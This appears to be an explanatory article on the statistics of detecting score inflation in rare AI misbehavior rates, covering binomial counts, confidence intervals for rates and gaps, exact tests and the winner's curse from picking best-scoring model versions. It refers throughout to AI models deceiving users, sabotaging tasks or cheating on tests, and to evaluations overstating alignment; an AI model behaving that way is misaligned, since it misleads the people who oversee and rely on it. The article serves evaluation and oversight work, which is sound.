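# How many fresh test items are needed to detect score inflation in rare AI misbehavior

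## What is score inflation in a misbehavior rate, and why is it hard to see when failures are rare?

Score inflation is the amount by which a test score overstates how well an AI model behaves because its developers used the same test while building it. A developer collects situations in which a model might deceive a user, sabotage a task or cheat, measures how often it does, and works to lower that rate. If the rate falls further on those situations than on new ones of the same kind, the score is inflated. A new test can reveal this, but current models fail some of these tests so rarely that the comparison involves only a few failures in each set. With so few failures, chance can hide a threefold difference between the true rates or make one appear where none exists.

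### Items, runs and the sign of the gap

A test item is one prompt, or one scenario in which the model acts as an agent with tools and a task. A run is one attempt by the model at one item. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, labels each run as misbehavior or not. The misbehavior rate is the share of each item's runs labeled as misbehavior, averaged over items.

Models produce text partly at random, so the same item can go well on one run and badly on the next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a small example of how far single runs can mislead. With one run per task, one setup of a coding agent scored 0.054 higher on average than another, and 0.300 higher on one particular task. When Jarmak ran every task three times per setup, the average lead shrank to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared.

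The original test is the set of items that developers looked at, trained near or selected on while building the model. A fresh test is a new set of items, built to the same specification, that played no part in development. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the gap:

gap = misbehavior rate on the fresh test − misbehavior rate on the original test

An inflated alignment score means a misbehavior rate that is too low, unlike an inflated school grade, which is too high. The fresh test therefore shows more misbehavior than the original, and the fresh rate minus the original rate is a positive gap. A model that fails 1% of the original items and 3% of the fresh ones has a gap of +2 percentage points.

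Those are observed rates, which would differ somewhat with another batch of items or another round of runs. The true rates are the values the observed rates would approach as the number of items and runs grew without limit, and the true gap is the difference between the true rates. Score inflation is the part of the true gap that exists because developers used the original test.

### How a test gets used up

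Developers have good reason to reuse tests, because without a fixed test they cannot tell whether a new version of a model behaves better than the last. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) starts from the premise that nobody can claim progress in alignment without measuring it. OpenAI uses fixed tests, which it calls "static evals", for known risks. The rest of its program consists of monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, which means deliberately trying to draw out bad behavior.

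Developers often learn of a risk because someone has seen a model misbehave. They can then write test items that provoke the failure and run them on each later version to see whether the failure has gone and whether it comes back. These items are especially hard to replace when the behavior is rare. In a comparison of its methods, OpenAI describes traditional evaluations as aimed at past or predicted risks, including behaviors that are extremely rare in deployment. Its alternative, which replays the openings of real conversations, represents only risks above a certain prevalence in current traffic. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep reusing purpose-built items for the rarest failures.

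Inflation can occur whenever the test influences how developers train or choose the model. Most directly, they may train it on the test items, paraphrases of them, or conversations that follow the same template. The model may then learn the right response to a certain kind of wording and little else. Targeted fixes can inflate the score more slowly. Developers read the transcripts of failed runs and adjust the training data or instructions until those failures stop, and the repair may cover the whole class of behavior or only the cases they read. Choosing among versions can inflate a score even if the model was never trained on the items, since a team that releases the best-scoring of many candidates tends to pick one that scored well partly by chance.

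Score inflation doesn't require bad faith, and a drop in the measured misbehavior rate is usually partly real. Suppose a model fails 5% of both the original test items and fresh ones before a round of fixes, and afterwards fails 1% of the original items and 3% of the fresh ones. Its failure rate on the original items fell by 4 percentage points, of which 2 are better behavior and 2 are inflation.

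Education researchers encountered score inflation decades earlier. In the early 1990s, Kentucky judged its schools by a state test, KIRIS, and scores rose sharply. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (RAND, 1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether the gains represented real learning by comparing them with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), an independent test on whose frameworks KIRIS was partly modeled. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but, Education Week (2008) reported, fell slightly on NAEP. In mathematics, Koretz and Barron found that Kentucky's NAEP gains were only about a quarter as large as its KIRIS gains, and no better than those typical of other states. In an earlier survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues, *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*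 (1996), teachers credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton later proposed a general scheme for separating meaningful gains from inflated ones in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2001). In another Education Week (2008) piece, Koretz argued that scores will inflate even on a test with exactly the right content if the people preparing for it can predict its content, format, style or scoring. By that standard, an alignment test whose items never change is about as vulnerable to inflation as a test can be.

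### Three sources of a gap

Finding more failures on fresh items does not yet establish inflation. An observed gap is a sum:

observed gap = score inflation + difference in difficulty + chance

The fresh items may be harder, because their writers understood the specification slightly differently or had learned from the first set which situations make models misbehave. Koretz and Barron's Kentucky comparison partly avoided this problem because it compared *gains* on two tests, so a constant difference in difficulty dropped out. Comparing one model's rates on an original and a fresh test does not remove that difference, so developers need another way to check that the two sets are equally hard, such as a reference model that nobody developed against the original test. A larger fresh test does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the rate on items that are too hard.

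Chance is the term that more evidence does shrink, and for rare failures it can swamp the other two.

### Counting rare failures

Very low misbehavior rates are common for strong models on simple tests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in the training data affects alignment, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions with one plainly misaligned option. With a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model chose that option less than 1% of the time. It chose it 99% of the time when told to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose, so it could evidently tell which option was misaligned. The researchers had expected low rates from commercial models, which go through extensive alignment training.

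Take a test of *n* items with one run each, and let every run have the same probability *p* of misbehavior, whatever happens on the others. The number of failures, *X*, then follows the binomial distribution, the one that governs the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin:

P(X = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Items differ in how likely they are to trigger misbehavior, but the formula still holds if the items are random draws from a large pool and *p* is the pool's average rate. Near-copies of one scenario would make it inaccurate, because a model that misbehaves on one tends to misbehave on the others.

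On average the test yields *np* failures. When *n* is large and *p* small, a simpler formula, the Poisson distribution, comes very close to the binomial. With λ = *np* for the expected number of failures,

P(X = k) ≈ e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

For 100 items and a true rate of 1%, λ is 1. The chance of seeing no failures is 36.6% under the binomial formula and 36.8% under the Poisson formula. The Poisson formula is useful because it depends on *n* only through λ. A test of 100 items at a rate of 1% and a test of 10,000 items at a rate of 0.01% produce practically the same spread of outcomes, because each yields one failure on average.

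The standard error measures how far an observed rate typically lands from the true one. For a true failure rate *p* measured on *n* items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 items and a 1% rate, that is about 1 percentage point, as large as the rate itself. Dividing the standard error by *p* gives the relative error, which for rare failures is close to 1/√(np), where *np* is the expected number of failures. The relative error is about 100% when a test is expected to produce one failure, 50% at four failures, and 10% at a hundred.

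### A tripled rate that often fails to show

Suppose now that inflation is real and severe. A model misbehaves on 1% of items like those in the original test and on 3% of fresh ones, the two sets are equally hard, and each contains 100 items. The binomial formula gives the chance of each number of failures:

| Failures seen | Original test (true rate 1%) | Fresh test (true rate 3%) |
|---|---|---|
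| 0 | 36.6% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 37.0% | 14.7% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 22.7% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 17.1% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 18.2% |

A developer who built a careful fresh test would find a gap of zero or less in 22.2% of repetitions, although the true rate on new items is three times the rate on the old ones. This happens whenever the fresh test shows no more failures than the original. Both tests have no failures with probability 0.366 × 0.048, or 1.7%. If the original has one failure, the fresh test may have none or one, which adds 7.2%. Two failures on the original add 7.8%, and three or more add 5.5%.

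A positive gap is often just as inconclusive. Three failures against one is the average result under this inflation, but it would also be unremarkable with no inflation. Statisticians therefore set a rule in advance to declare a difference only when the result would be surprising if none existed. By convention, they often cap the false-positive rate, which is the probability of declaring a difference when none exists, at 5%.

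When two tests are the same size and failures are rare, such a rule can be worked out almost entirely with coin-toss probabilities. If the true failure rates are equal, each failure is as likely to have come from one test as from the other. Four failures on the fresh test and none on the original are then like four heads in a row, which has a 1 in 16 chance (6.3%), above the cap. Five to none has a 1 in 32 chance (3.1%), below the cap. If the original test has one failure, seven failures on the fresh test are needed to get below the cap.

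Power is the probability that the planned comparison detects inflation of a stated size when it exists. Here, with true rates of 1% and 3%, the chance of reaching five failures to none, seven to one or a more lopsided count is about 8%. In another 70% or so of repetitions, the fresh test produces more failures, but too few to rule out luck. The rule is also stricter than its 5% cap on false alarms requires, because failures come in whole numbers and no cutoff gives a rate of exactly 5%. If both true rates were 1%, it would raise a false alarm in about one in 800 comparisons, while the cap would allow one in 20.

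Jarmak points out two consequences of low power, and both are severe here. First, a result of "no significant difference" is informative only about differences that the experiment had a good chance of detecting, and this one had little chance of detecting a tripling. Second, estimates that do reach significance tend to exaggerate the difference, because only unusually large ones reach it. With 100 items per test, the smallest significant gap is five failures to none, or 5 percentage points. The true gap is 2 points, so a developer who detected the inflation would report it as at least two and a half times its real size.

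When failures are rare, nearly all the information about the ratio of two failure rates comes from the number of failures rather than the number of items. If failures are common, 100 items per test is ample. With true rates of 10% and 30%, also a tripling, the two tests would yield about 10 and 30 failures, and the fresh test would show no excess of failures in fewer than one repetition in a thousand. With 10,000 items per test and true rates of 0.01% and 0.03%, the expected counts are again one and three, and the chance that the fresh test shows no excess is 22.5%, almost exactly what it was with 100 items.

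## How uncertain is a rare rate, and how uncertain is the gap between two of them?

The binomial formula gives the chance of each number of failures when the true rate is known. Developers instead have a count, perhaps two failures or none, and want to know which true rates could plausibly have produced it. A confidence interval is a range of such rates, calculated by a procedure that should capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. The procedure's coverage is the share of repeated tests in which it actually captures the true rate.

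Like the binomial formula, these interval formulas assume one run per item and no near-copies among the items. If runs are correlated, the intervals need to be wider.

### The textbook interval

Introductory courses teach the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With p̂ for the observed rate on *n* items, that is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The multiplier comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the center. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies its use, because averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. Since the true rate is unknown, the formula uses the observed rate, which makes the interval unreliable when failures are rare. If a model passes all 500 items, p̂ is 0, the estimated standard error is 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, 500 clean runs would prove that the model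 never misbehaves. One failure in 100 items gives an interval from −0.95% to +2.95%, which includes impossible negative rates.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the resulting errors by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items) and counted how often an interval contained the true rate. At 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times to see how much the average moves, also fell short. If a 500-item test has no failures, every resample also has none, so the bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty.

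The 92.5% coverage is an average over true rates, most of which were far from zero. Coverage is much lower when failures are rare. With a true failure rate of 1% and 100 items, the textbook interval has a coverage of 63%, calculated from the binomial formula. In 36.6% of such tests no failures appear, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true rate.

Testing more items improves coverage less than one would expect. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. It climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 items, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the formula's interval after a single failure has an upper end of about 2.96/*n*. This is just above 0.5% at 591 items and just below it at 592, so the interval from any test with exactly one failure no longer includes the true rate. Coverage recovers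 to 94.8% at 953 items and falls to 85.2% at 954, when the same thing happens to tests with two failures.

### Zero failures and the rule of three

A clean test does carry information about the true rate, because high rates would rarely produce one. If every item has probability *p* of failure, *n* items all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound, find the rate at which a clean test would be a 1-in-20 event:

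(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of the first line gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n, or roughly 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were then reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations.

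| Items, all passed | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper bound | The same as odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.00% | 2.95% | 1 in 34 |
| 520 | 0.58% | 0.57% | 1 in 174 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 1 in 701 |

The two larger sizes come from real safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. A model that passes all of AdvBench could still fail one in 174 prompts of the same kind.

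The 0.57% bound means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty 520-item tests would show no misbehavior. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test.

### Three intervals for a handful of failures

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. Its upper end is the rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which the probability of seeing that number or more is 2.5%. For a test with no failures, the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), somewhat above the one-sided bound, because a two-sided interval allows only half of the 5% error at each end. The interval is "exact" in the sense that its coverage never falls below 95%.

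The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but repairs the substitution. For each candidate rate *p*, it computes the standard error that *p* itself would imply, and it keeps the candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation for *X* failures gives

(X + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± [1.96√n/(n + 3.84)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + 0.96/n)

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, meaning that one states beforehand how plausible each rate is (the prior) and then updates this with the data. The Jeffreys prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, which puts extra weight near 0 and 1. After *X* failures in *n* items, the updated distribution is beta with parameters *X* + ½ and *n* − *X* + ½, and the interval is its middle 95%. When there are no failures, the lower end is set to 0.

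On a test of 500 items, the four methods give:

| Method | 0 failures | 2 failures | 8 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −0.15% to 0.95% | 0.50% to 2.70% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 0.74% | 0.05% to 1.44% | 0.69% to 3.13% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.76% | 0.11% to 1.45% | 0.81% to 3.13% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 0.50% | 0.08% to 1.28% | 0.76% to 3.00% |

Brown and colleagues recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 observations. Above that, they found both very similar to the Agresti-Coull interval, a simplified relative of Wilson's. They preferred Agresti-Coull for these larger samples because it is simpler. They called the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative", meaning wider than 95% coverage requires. Bowyer and colleagues also favored Wilson, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible.

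That advice needs adjusting for rare failures. With 100 items and a true rate of 1%, Wilson's coverage is 92%, while Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys both reach 98%. Brown and colleagues found that Wilson's coverage drops to 84% on large tests when the true rate is about 0.18/*n*, where *n* is the number of items. At that rate, about one test in six has at least one failure, and a single failure puts the lower end of Wilson's interval above the true rate. The upper end of the Jeffreys interval is too low after a test with no failures, and Brown and colleagues replaced it with Clopper-Pearson's in a modified version.

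The choice of interval depends on the claim. A developer who wants to state an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves should use Clopper-Pearson, because its coverage guarantee holds however rare the behavior is. Wilson works well for describing a rate based on several failures and for building intervals on the gap between two rates. Jeffreys suits someone who cares about average coverage and accepts the adjustment it needs when there are zero failures.

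Bayesian methods are particularly difficult to apply when a test finds no failures. Winkler and colleagues (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warned that different priors, all meant to express ignorance, can then give conflicting advice. After 520 passes and no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57% with the uniform prior and 0.37% with the Jeffreys prior. Winkler and colleagues advised building real knowledge into the prior. Bowyer and colleagues were warier, since such knowledge is often unreliable and a subjective choice can bias the result. A developer assessing its own model has an obvious reason to prefer a favorable prior, which is an argument for Bowyer and colleagues' caution.

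All these methods need the number of failures and the number of items, and developers often publish neither. In nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with both exact numbers. It was in the Claude 2 model card, where Anthropic reported that the model had answered more harmfully than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. The Clopper-Pearson interval for that count runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, so the upper end is about nine times the lower.

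### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur's paper, from July 2026, also measures the weight of a clean result as evidence. It compares two hypotheses: that the model has an elevated failure rate *p*, or that it has an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and the further it falls below 1, the more the result favors the acceptable rate. For *n* items without a failure, the ratio is

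[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

A model with an elevated misbehavior rate of 0.1% passes all 520 items with probability 0.999^520, or 59.4%. A model with an acceptable rate of 0.05% does so with probability 0.9995^520, or 77.1%. Dividing the first probability by the second gives Kaur's figure of 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would give the elevated one a probability of 44% after seeing a model pass every item.

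Kaur calls the 59.4% the probability of false certification, meaning the chance that a model with a given failure rate shows no failures on the test. This probability is still 12.2% with 2,100 items, and getting it below 5% takes 2,995. At a true rate of 1%, 299 items are enough to get it below 5%. The formula (1 − p)^n reproduces all of these numbers. The rule of three comes from the same formula, but here the unknown is n, the number of items.

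What if the same test had produced one failure? A single failure has a likelihood ratio of

(1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^(n − 1)

which for the same rates comes to 1.54. That would raise a probability of 50% to 61%, so here the failure is stronger evidence than the clean result. The order depends on the rate. When *p* is small, a clean result shifts the logarithm of the odds by about np(1 − r) toward safety, and a single failure shifts it by about ln(1/r) − np(1 − r) toward danger. Setting these equal gives Kaur's crossing rate:

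p = ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

When the choice is between an elevated rate and half that rate, no failures and one failure are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, if the elevated rate would produce an average of ln 2, or about 0.7, failures on the test. For 520 items, that elevated rate is 0.133%. Below it, seeing no failures is weaker evidence than seeing one. Recomputing both ratios at 0.133% without the approximation confirms that they balance.

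Kaur's summary needs a qualification for rates above the crossing rate, which is 0.133% here. The paper reports that at a rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 items provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. The arithmetic is right, but at that rate a single failure also favors the safer hypothesis. The elevated rate predicts 5.2 failures and the acceptable rate predicts 2.6, so one failure is fewer than either predicts and much more likely under the acceptable rate. The likelihood ratio of the elevated rate to the acceptable one is 0.15 after one failure and 0.07 after a clean result. Kaur notes later that a single failure changes direction at twice the crossing rate, or 0.267%. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only at rates between 0.133% and 0.267%.

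The formula also implies a limit on what clean results can show. Kaur calculates that if a test is limited to 100,000 independent items and the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%, even a run with no failures cannot halve the odds of that rate relative to a rate half as large. For such rare behaviors, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of running larger tests. A reproduced failure establishes that the model can misbehave in that way, while any number of clean runs provides little evidence about whether it can.

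### An interval for the gap

Both rates in a gap are uncertain, so the gap needs its own interval. Comparing the two rates' upper bounds can mislead. Suppose a model shows no misbehavior on an original test of 100 items or a fresh test of 520. The upper bounds are 2.95% and 0.57%, so the model seems safer on fresh items, but the bounds differ only because the tests differ in size. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives doctors a similar warning that the rule of three is deliberately pessimistic and that comparisons built on it can be incoherent.

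Suppose a model fails 2 of 500 original items and 8 of 500 fresh ones. The observed rates are 0.4% and 1.6%, so the gap is 1.2 percentage points and the fresh rate is four times the original one. The textbook method adds the two squared standard errors, takes the square root and multiplies by 1.96 to get the margin of error, which puts the 95% interval for the gap at −0.03 to +2.43 points. This method has the same fault as the single-rate formula. If the counts were 0 and 4 in 500, the original test would contribute no uncertainty, and the interval would run from +0.02 to +1.58 points. Because that interval excludes zero, a developer would report inflation, even though a split of four failures to none could well be luck.

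The statistician Robert Newcombe compared eleven methods for this problem in 1998 and, as the CBU statistics Wiki summarizes it, recommended the two-sample counterpart of the Wilson interval. It takes four steps, shown here in percentage points for 2 and 8 failures in 500:

1. Compute a Wilson interval for each rate. The original test gives 0.110 to 1.447 and the fresh test 0.813 to 3.125.
2. For the lower end of the gap, take the two distances that would shrink it. The fresh rate may be lower than observed, by 1.600 − 0.813 = 0.787, and the original rate may be higher, by 1.447 − 0.400 = 1.047.
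3. Square these distances, add them and take the square root, which gives 1.310. The lower end is 1.200 − 1.310 = −0.11.
4. For the upper end, take the distances that would widen the gap, 3.125 − 1.600 = 1.525 and 0.400 − 0.110 = 0.290. They combine to 1.552, and the upper end is 1.200 + 1.552 = +2.75.

The method squares the distances because the errors of the two tests are independent. Both rates are unlikely to be off by their full margin in the unfavorable direction at once, so adding the distances directly would overstate the uncertainty. The method also gives sensible intervals when a test has no failures. For 0 failures in one test of 500 items and 4 in another, the interval for the gap is −0.11 to +2.04 percentage points. For two tests of 500 with no failures, it is −0.76 to +0.76.

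Two other methods are in common use. Agresti and Caffo's method adds one failure and one pass to each test, then applies the textbook formula. The arithmetic is simple enough to do mentally, and the added results keep the interval from collapsing. Miettinen and Nurminen's method checks a range of candidate gaps. For each one, it finds the best-fitting pair of rates that differ by that amount, computes the standard error from that pair, and includes the candidate in the interval if the observed gap is within 1.96 standard errors of it. This method needs a computer but is well established. *Confidence intervals for Proportions*, an online guide to methods for clinical trials, says the US Food and Drug Administration appears to have preferred it in recent years for differences between two proportions.

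| Method | Interval for the gap, 2 and 8 failures in 500 |
|---|---|
| Textbook | −0.03 to +2.43 points |
| Agresti-Caffo | −0.15 to +2.54 points |
| Newcombe | −0.11 to +2.75 points |
| Miettinen-Nurminen | −0.04 to +2.77 points |

All four intervals just include zero. With larger counts, the choice of method hardly matters. In an example in *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, with 36 responders among 154 patients and 12 among 77, Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −3.6 to +17.5 percentage points and Miettinen and Nurminen's from −3.6 to +17.7.

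In *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) preferred Newcombe's method for samples of more than 30 because it handles proportions near 0 or 1 slightly better than the other two methods. The case of four failures to none supports their preference, since Miettinen and Nurminen's interval just excludes zero there and Newcombe's does not. They also judged the textbook interval roughly sound for samples of at least 100 observations each, although they found lower coverage for proportions below 5%. Meeting that threshold does not make the interval reliable for misbehavior rates of 1% or less, because its reliability depends on the expected number of failures.

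Bowyer and colleagues would use a Bayesian interval here too. To get it, draw many pairs of rates from the two updated distributions and take the middle 95% of the differences. The same draws give the probability that the fresh rate is higher. With uniform priors, 2 failures in 500 old items and 8 in 500 fresh ones, that probability is about 97%. It is easier to understand than a confidence interval, but uniform priors treat a misbehavior rate of 50% as just as plausible before the test as one of 0.5%.

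### Exact tests

An interval shows how large the gap may be. A significance test checks only whether equal rates could easily have produced the observed split. Its p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided if the true rates were equal.

Fisher's exact test treats the total number of failures as fixed, which in the example is ten out of 1,000 items. If both tests had the same true rate, every set of ten items would be equally likely to be the set that failed, and 5.4% of these sets include eight or more items from the fresh test. This is slightly below the 5.5% chance of eight or more heads in ten coin tosses, because no item can fail twice. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles the probability, giving a two-sided p-value of 0.11.

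Pearson's chi-squared test, which relies on the bell curve, gives 0.057 for the same data. A compromise called the mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.064. Fisher's test never exceeds its stated false-positive rate but, like the coin-toss rule for tests of equal size, usually stays far below it. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found its corresponding intervals too wide. The chi-squared test can give too many false positives. For four failures to none, it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.045, although four failures would all fall on the same side by chance one time in eight.

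A developer who only cares whether scores are inflated can run a one-sided test, which halves the p-values to 0.054 for Fisher, 0.032 for mid-p and 0.028 for chi-squared. With a cap of 5%, the same ten failures are significant under mid-p and chi-squared but not under Fisher. Fagerland and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. In a trial of adrenaline for children in cardiac arrest, 7 of 34 survived 24 hours on the standard dose and 1 of 34 on a high dose. The investigators reported a p-value of 0.054 from Fisher's test. A mid-p test gives 0.030, and an exact test that does not fix the total gives 0.028. Because choosing a test after seeing the data can change the conclusion, the developer should name the test and its direction before running the fresh items.

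### The ratio of the two rates

For rare misbehavior the ratio is often the more natural measure. A gap of 1.2 points means something different for a model that fails 0.4% of the original items than for one that fails 20%, whereas "four times as often" describes the change in relative terms. The simplest interval, due to Katz, works with the logarithm of the ratio. Its standard error is

√(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ − 1/n₁ − 1/n₂)

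where X₁ and X₂ are the two numbers of failures and n₁ and n₂ the two numbers of items. With 8 and 2 failures in 500 each, this is 0.788. Multiplying by 1.96, adding to and subtracting from ln 4, and converting back gives 0.85 to 18.7. The terms 1/8 and 1/2 supply nearly all of the standard error, and the two failures on the original test contribute four times as much to its square as the eight on the fresh one. The number of items barely enters.

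Katz's formula fails when either test finds no misbehavior, because it would divide by zero. Fagerland and colleagues recommend Koopman's interval, which applies the idea behind Wilson's interval to ratios and gives 0.97 to 16.6 here. They caution that its coverage can fall below the nominal level when proportions are small and the two samples differ in size, as is likely for a developer with a long-used original test and a small fresh one.

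For tests of equal size, a cautious alternative needs only the exact interval for a single proportion. Eight of the ten failures came from the fresh test, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for that share runs from 44% to 97%. A share *s* corresponds to a ratio of s/(1 − s), so the ratio of the fresh failure rate to the original rate lies between about 0.8 and 39. If the original test has no failures, the ratio has no upper limit, but the lower limit is still useful. In that case, the lower limit is 0.9 with five fresh failures and 1.2 with six, so at least six are needed to establish a higher rate at the two-sided 95% level.

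### Why overlapping intervals prove little

Reports often show each rate with its own error bar, and readers check whether the bars overlap. For 2 and 8 failures in 500, the Wilson intervals overlap, at 0.11% to 1.45% and 0.81% to 3.13%. The interval for the gap also includes zero, so the two checks agree here, but error bars can overlap even when the interval for the gap excludes zero.

If the fresh count were 10 instead of 8, the fresh interval would be 1.09% to 3.64%, which still overlaps with the original one. But the lower end of Newcombe's interval for the gap would be +0.21 points, and even the cautious Fisher test would give a two-sided p-value of 0.04. A reader who relied on the overlap would dismiss a difference that both methods detect.

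The bars stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds the sum of the fresh rate's lower margin and the original rate's upper margin, which is 0.91 + 1.05 = 1.96 points. The gap becomes significant when it exceeds the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 1.39 points. The observed gap of 1.6 points is therefore significant even though the bars overlap. For two equally precise rates with many failures each, requiring the 95% intervals to separate gives a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, a standard so strict that it often misses real inflation.

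Some readers apply a looser check and ask whether one test's observed rate falls outside the other test's interval. This ignores the uncertainty in the first rate. Under the same conditions, it wrongly finds a difference in about 17% of comparisons between equal rates.

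## How large a gap does picking the best-scoring version create by itself?

Developers often test many versions and release the one with the fewest failures. That version's low failure rate is partly luck, so it tends to rise on new items. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a case of regression to the mean, the tendency for extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The usual confidence intervals for a rate don't account for this, because they assume that developers chose the version before anyone saw its score.

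### Twenty equally good versions

Suppose a developer runs 20 versions of a model once each on the same 500 items. Every version has a true misbehavior rate of 1%, and we assume for now that the versions fail independently of one another. Each version fails 5 times on average, but the counts vary, and the developer picks the version with the fewest failures.

The average of a count equals the probability that it is at least 1, plus the probability that it is at least 2, and so on. The lowest of 20 counts is at least *k* only if all 20 are, so

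E[lowest count] = P(X ≥ 1)^20 + P(X ≥ 2)^20 + P(X ≥ 3)^20 + …

where *X* is one version's number of failures. The binomial formula supplies the probabilities:

| k | One version has at least k failures | All 20 versions do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 87.6% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 44.4% |
| 3 | 87.7% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The last column adds up to 1.39 failures, so the developer reports an average rate of 1.39/500, or 0.28%. On fresh items, the chosen version fails 1% of the time, as any of the others would. The expected gap is therefore 1.00 − 0.28 = 0.72 percentage points, and the rate on fresh items is 3.6 times the average reported rate.

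Selection also makes the intervals and tests less reliable. After no failures in 500 items, the Clopper-Pearson interval has an upper limit of 0.74%, which is below the true rate. A version chosen in advance has no failures in 0.7% of tests, compared with 12.4% for the best of 20 versions and 48% for the best of 100. If the developer then uses the one-sided coin-toss rule with a 5% cap to compare the winner's original count with its count on 500 fresh items, they will declare a difference in about 20% of repetitions, compared with about 2% for a version not selected by score.

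### More versions, more items, shared failures

The same sum gives the gap for other cases, all with a true rate of 1%:

| Versions | Items | Expected failures per version | Expected lowest count | Reported rate | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 5 | 3.8 | 0.75% | 0.25 points |
| 5 | 500 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.52% | 0.48 points |
| 20 | 500 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.28% | 0.72 points |
| 100 | 500 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.11% | 0.89 points |
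| 20 | 100 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.00% | 1.00 point |
| 20 | 2,000 | 20 | 12.2 | 0.61% | 0.39 points |
| 20 | 10,000 | 100 | 82 | 0.82% | 0.18 points |

Most of the gap comes from the first few versions. Going from one version to five widens it by 0.48 points, while going from 20 to 100 adds only 0.17. The gap cannot exceed the true rate, because a reported rate cannot fall below zero. With 100 items, the best of 20 versions almost always shows no misbehavior, which makes the gap equal to the true rate.

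When failures are plentiful, a bell-curve shortcut works:

expected gap ≈ κ × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here κ is the expected highest value among that many draws from a standard bell curve. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. For 20, κ is 1.87. With 10,000 items, the shortcut gives 0.19 points, close to the exact 0.18. With 500 items it gives 0.83 points, which is too high, and with 100 it gives 1.86 points, which is more than the entire rate.

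Picking the best score also inflates results on capability leaderboards, where failures are common. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of the tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far each sample's winner exceeded its own score on the full set. After rescaling for sample size, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. An error of 0.9 points is minor for a model that fails a fifth of its tasks, but in the 20-version example, a slightly smaller gap in points puts the winner's measured misbehavior rate almost three quarters below its true rate.

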